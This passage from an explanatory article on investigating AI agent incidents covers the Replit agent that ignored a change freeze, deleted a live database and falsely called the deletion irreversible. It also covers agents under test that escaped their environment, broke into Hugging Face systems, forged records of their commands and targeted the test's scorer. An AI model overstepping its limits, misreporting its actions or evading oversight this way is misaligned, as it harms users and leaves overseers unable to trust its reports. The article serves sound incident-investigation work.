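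A better test of the advice would start from several copies of the agent's session, saved before anyone had asked it to explain. An investigator could ask one copy what happened with the installation, and ask another to go through the commands and say what permission it had for each one. The investigator could ask a third "Why did you ignore the order to stand down?" and a fourth "What technical fault stopped the installation?", collecting several replies to each question. If the neutral step-by-step question brought out the violation about as often as the accusing one, the disclosures could be credited to the step-by-step structure. If the agent blamed a technical fault whenever the question mentioned one, its answers would mostly reflect the wording.

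Structured questions are the part of the recommendation worth keeping, because they can cover every step without assuming a cause. The unprompted report is also worth keeping because it shows what the agent leaves out when nobody asks.

### A rollback that was supposedly impossible

Logs show what an agent did, but its claims about what can still be done need a different check. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent reportedly ignored a freeze on changes and wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

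According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" to clear the data. When he then asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, it said it had. When he asked about a rollback, which would return the database to an earlier state, it said the deletion was irreversible.

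His question about the deletion was leading, but the confession was true in its main point. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (data in live use). The claim about the rollback was false. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports Masad's reply that the company had backups and a one-click restore. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, quotes an article based on an interview with Masad, which reported that Replit recovered the data.

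The agent's confession may have made its claim about the rollback more believable, since an agent that has just admitted a serious mistake seems unlikely to exaggerate the damage. But only the platform's documentation or an attempted restore could show whether the data was recoverable. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported as fact that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

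The agent also said it had panicked in response to empty queries (database requests that returned nothing). A log could show whether such queries came just before the deletion, but not whether the agent panicked. None of these reports describes a test of whether empty queries lead the agent to delete data. Most of the detail comes from conversations that Lemkin posted himself, so outsiders can check his quotations but not the commands behind them.

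### When nobody could question the agents

The largest published investigation of this kind did not include an interview with the main model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for the research group Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

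About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one experimental model. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The main analyses they list all use saved records, which were about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Wijk and colleagues also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

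The agents wrote this reasoning while they were working, but Wijk and colleagues still label the motives they found in it "detected apparent reasoning". Software found an interest in the test's automatic scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest period, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

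Some of the agents' reasoning was factually wrong but still helped explain their motives. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. This belief helps explain why many agents worked on ways to forge their transcripts. The investigators could compare what the agents wrote with what they did, so this explanation is stronger than one based only on the agents' statements.

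Logs deserve more trust than an agent's account only if the agent could not change them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, Wijk and colleagues found places where an agent had made the record of a command or its result differ from what really happened. All the forgeries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Incomplete logs can mislead as well. OpenAI estimated that the team's first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators learned of the successful forgeries only after receiving the larger set. To check how complete that set was, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They found it for 93 and identified the likely sender of six more.

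The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, do much of the reading. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the summary did not make the deception clear. Another session, reviewing the same episode, suggested that the first summary might even have overstated the concern. A second model's account of an agent therefore also needs checking against the transcript.

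In its technical report, OpenAI relied on matching records. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to a break-in, and its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies gathered this evidence separately, so the match was much stronger evidence than a repeated statement by one agent. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticizes the report for including essentially none of the models' own reasoning.

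Part of the cause may lie in the agents' training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that models had sometimes received rewards in training after getting around broken or missing tools by unintended methods, and it thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour. An agent's context does not include a history of its training rewards, so even a sincere explanation could have missed this.

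The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would also like investigators to ask whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Answering that question would probably take new runs, and it was outside the scope of the work by Wijk and colleagues. Rerunning the agents would also have been dangerous, because they had escaped from the environment that was supposed to make testing them safe.

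### An order of work for an investigator

The order of the steps matters because some destroy evidence that others need. An investigator should first stop the agent and cut off its access, then copy the records to a place where the agent cannot write. The copy should include the conversation, the command log, any saved reasoning, the agent's instructions, the model version and settings, and the state of the affected files. Urgent repairs may have to come first, but even a quick copy of the damaged state beforehand is useful.

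The next step is to list each of the agent's claims on its own line and sort them into claims about what happened, why it happened and what is possible now. "The installation failed because a program was missing" contains at least two claims, and in Cincinnati the records contradicted one of them. Separating the claims keeps a true one from making a false one seem more credible.

The investigator can then check the agent's claims about events against the records, without asking the agent anything. To catch omissions, she should also compare the files before and after the incident, not just look up what the agent mentioned. To check claims about what is possible now, she needs documentation or a careful trial, ideally on a copy of the data.

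Asking the agent for more is worthwhile only after that. The investigator should put each question to a separate copy of the session, as it stood before anyone asked for an explanation, with the tools switched off so that the agent can't take further actions or read the log and present its contents as memory. She should ask open questions, such as "What happened with the installation?", before pointed ones. The order matters even with separate copies, because she may word later questions to fit an answer she has already seen. She should publish the questions with the answers.

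If a possible cause remains, she can change it and rerun the task in a restored copy of the original system, with dummy accounts and no connection to anything real. Cuadros and Maiga say their case would need an experiment that varies only whether the agent sees the article. The count of installations should include attempts, since a safe copy may block them.

Such an experiment could take many runs. The lab's agent had worked for about two weeks without a comparable installation, though the combination of article, order and "continué" had come up only once. If that combination led to an installation in 2 per cent of runs, the investigator would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

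The final report should state the support for each claim separately. In the Replit case, the company confirmed the deletion, the recovery showed that it was not irreversible, and the claim that the agent panicked is untested. A single verdict such as "the agent admitted everything" would hide those differences.

An ordinary user can do much of this, although with less complete records.

| Step | What an ordinary user can do | What may get in the way |
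|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Disconnect the agent from accounts, save the conversation and export any activity history | The app may hide the commands or reasoning |
| List the claims | Write them out and sort them | Nothing |
| Check the events | Look at sent mail, file version history, bank records or booking confirmations | Some services keep no history |
| Branch before asking | Use a branch command, or paste the transcript into a new chat without tools | A pasted transcript lacks any hidden reasoning |
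| Ask openly, then pointedly | Ask each question several times in separate branches | The agent may have saved its first account in memory |
| Rerun safely | Use copies of files in a test folder and a spare email account | The model may have changed |
| Report the support | Send the maker the records with the agent's claims | The maker may not share its own logs |

In the invented email case, the tenant disconnects the assistant, saves the conversation and opens her sent folder. The notice is there, and the landlord has already acknowledged it, so the assistant's story about the mail server is false. She writes to the landlord at once to correct the notice. She can look into the reason for the "30" after she has set up a spare email account, where another wrong notice would reach only her.
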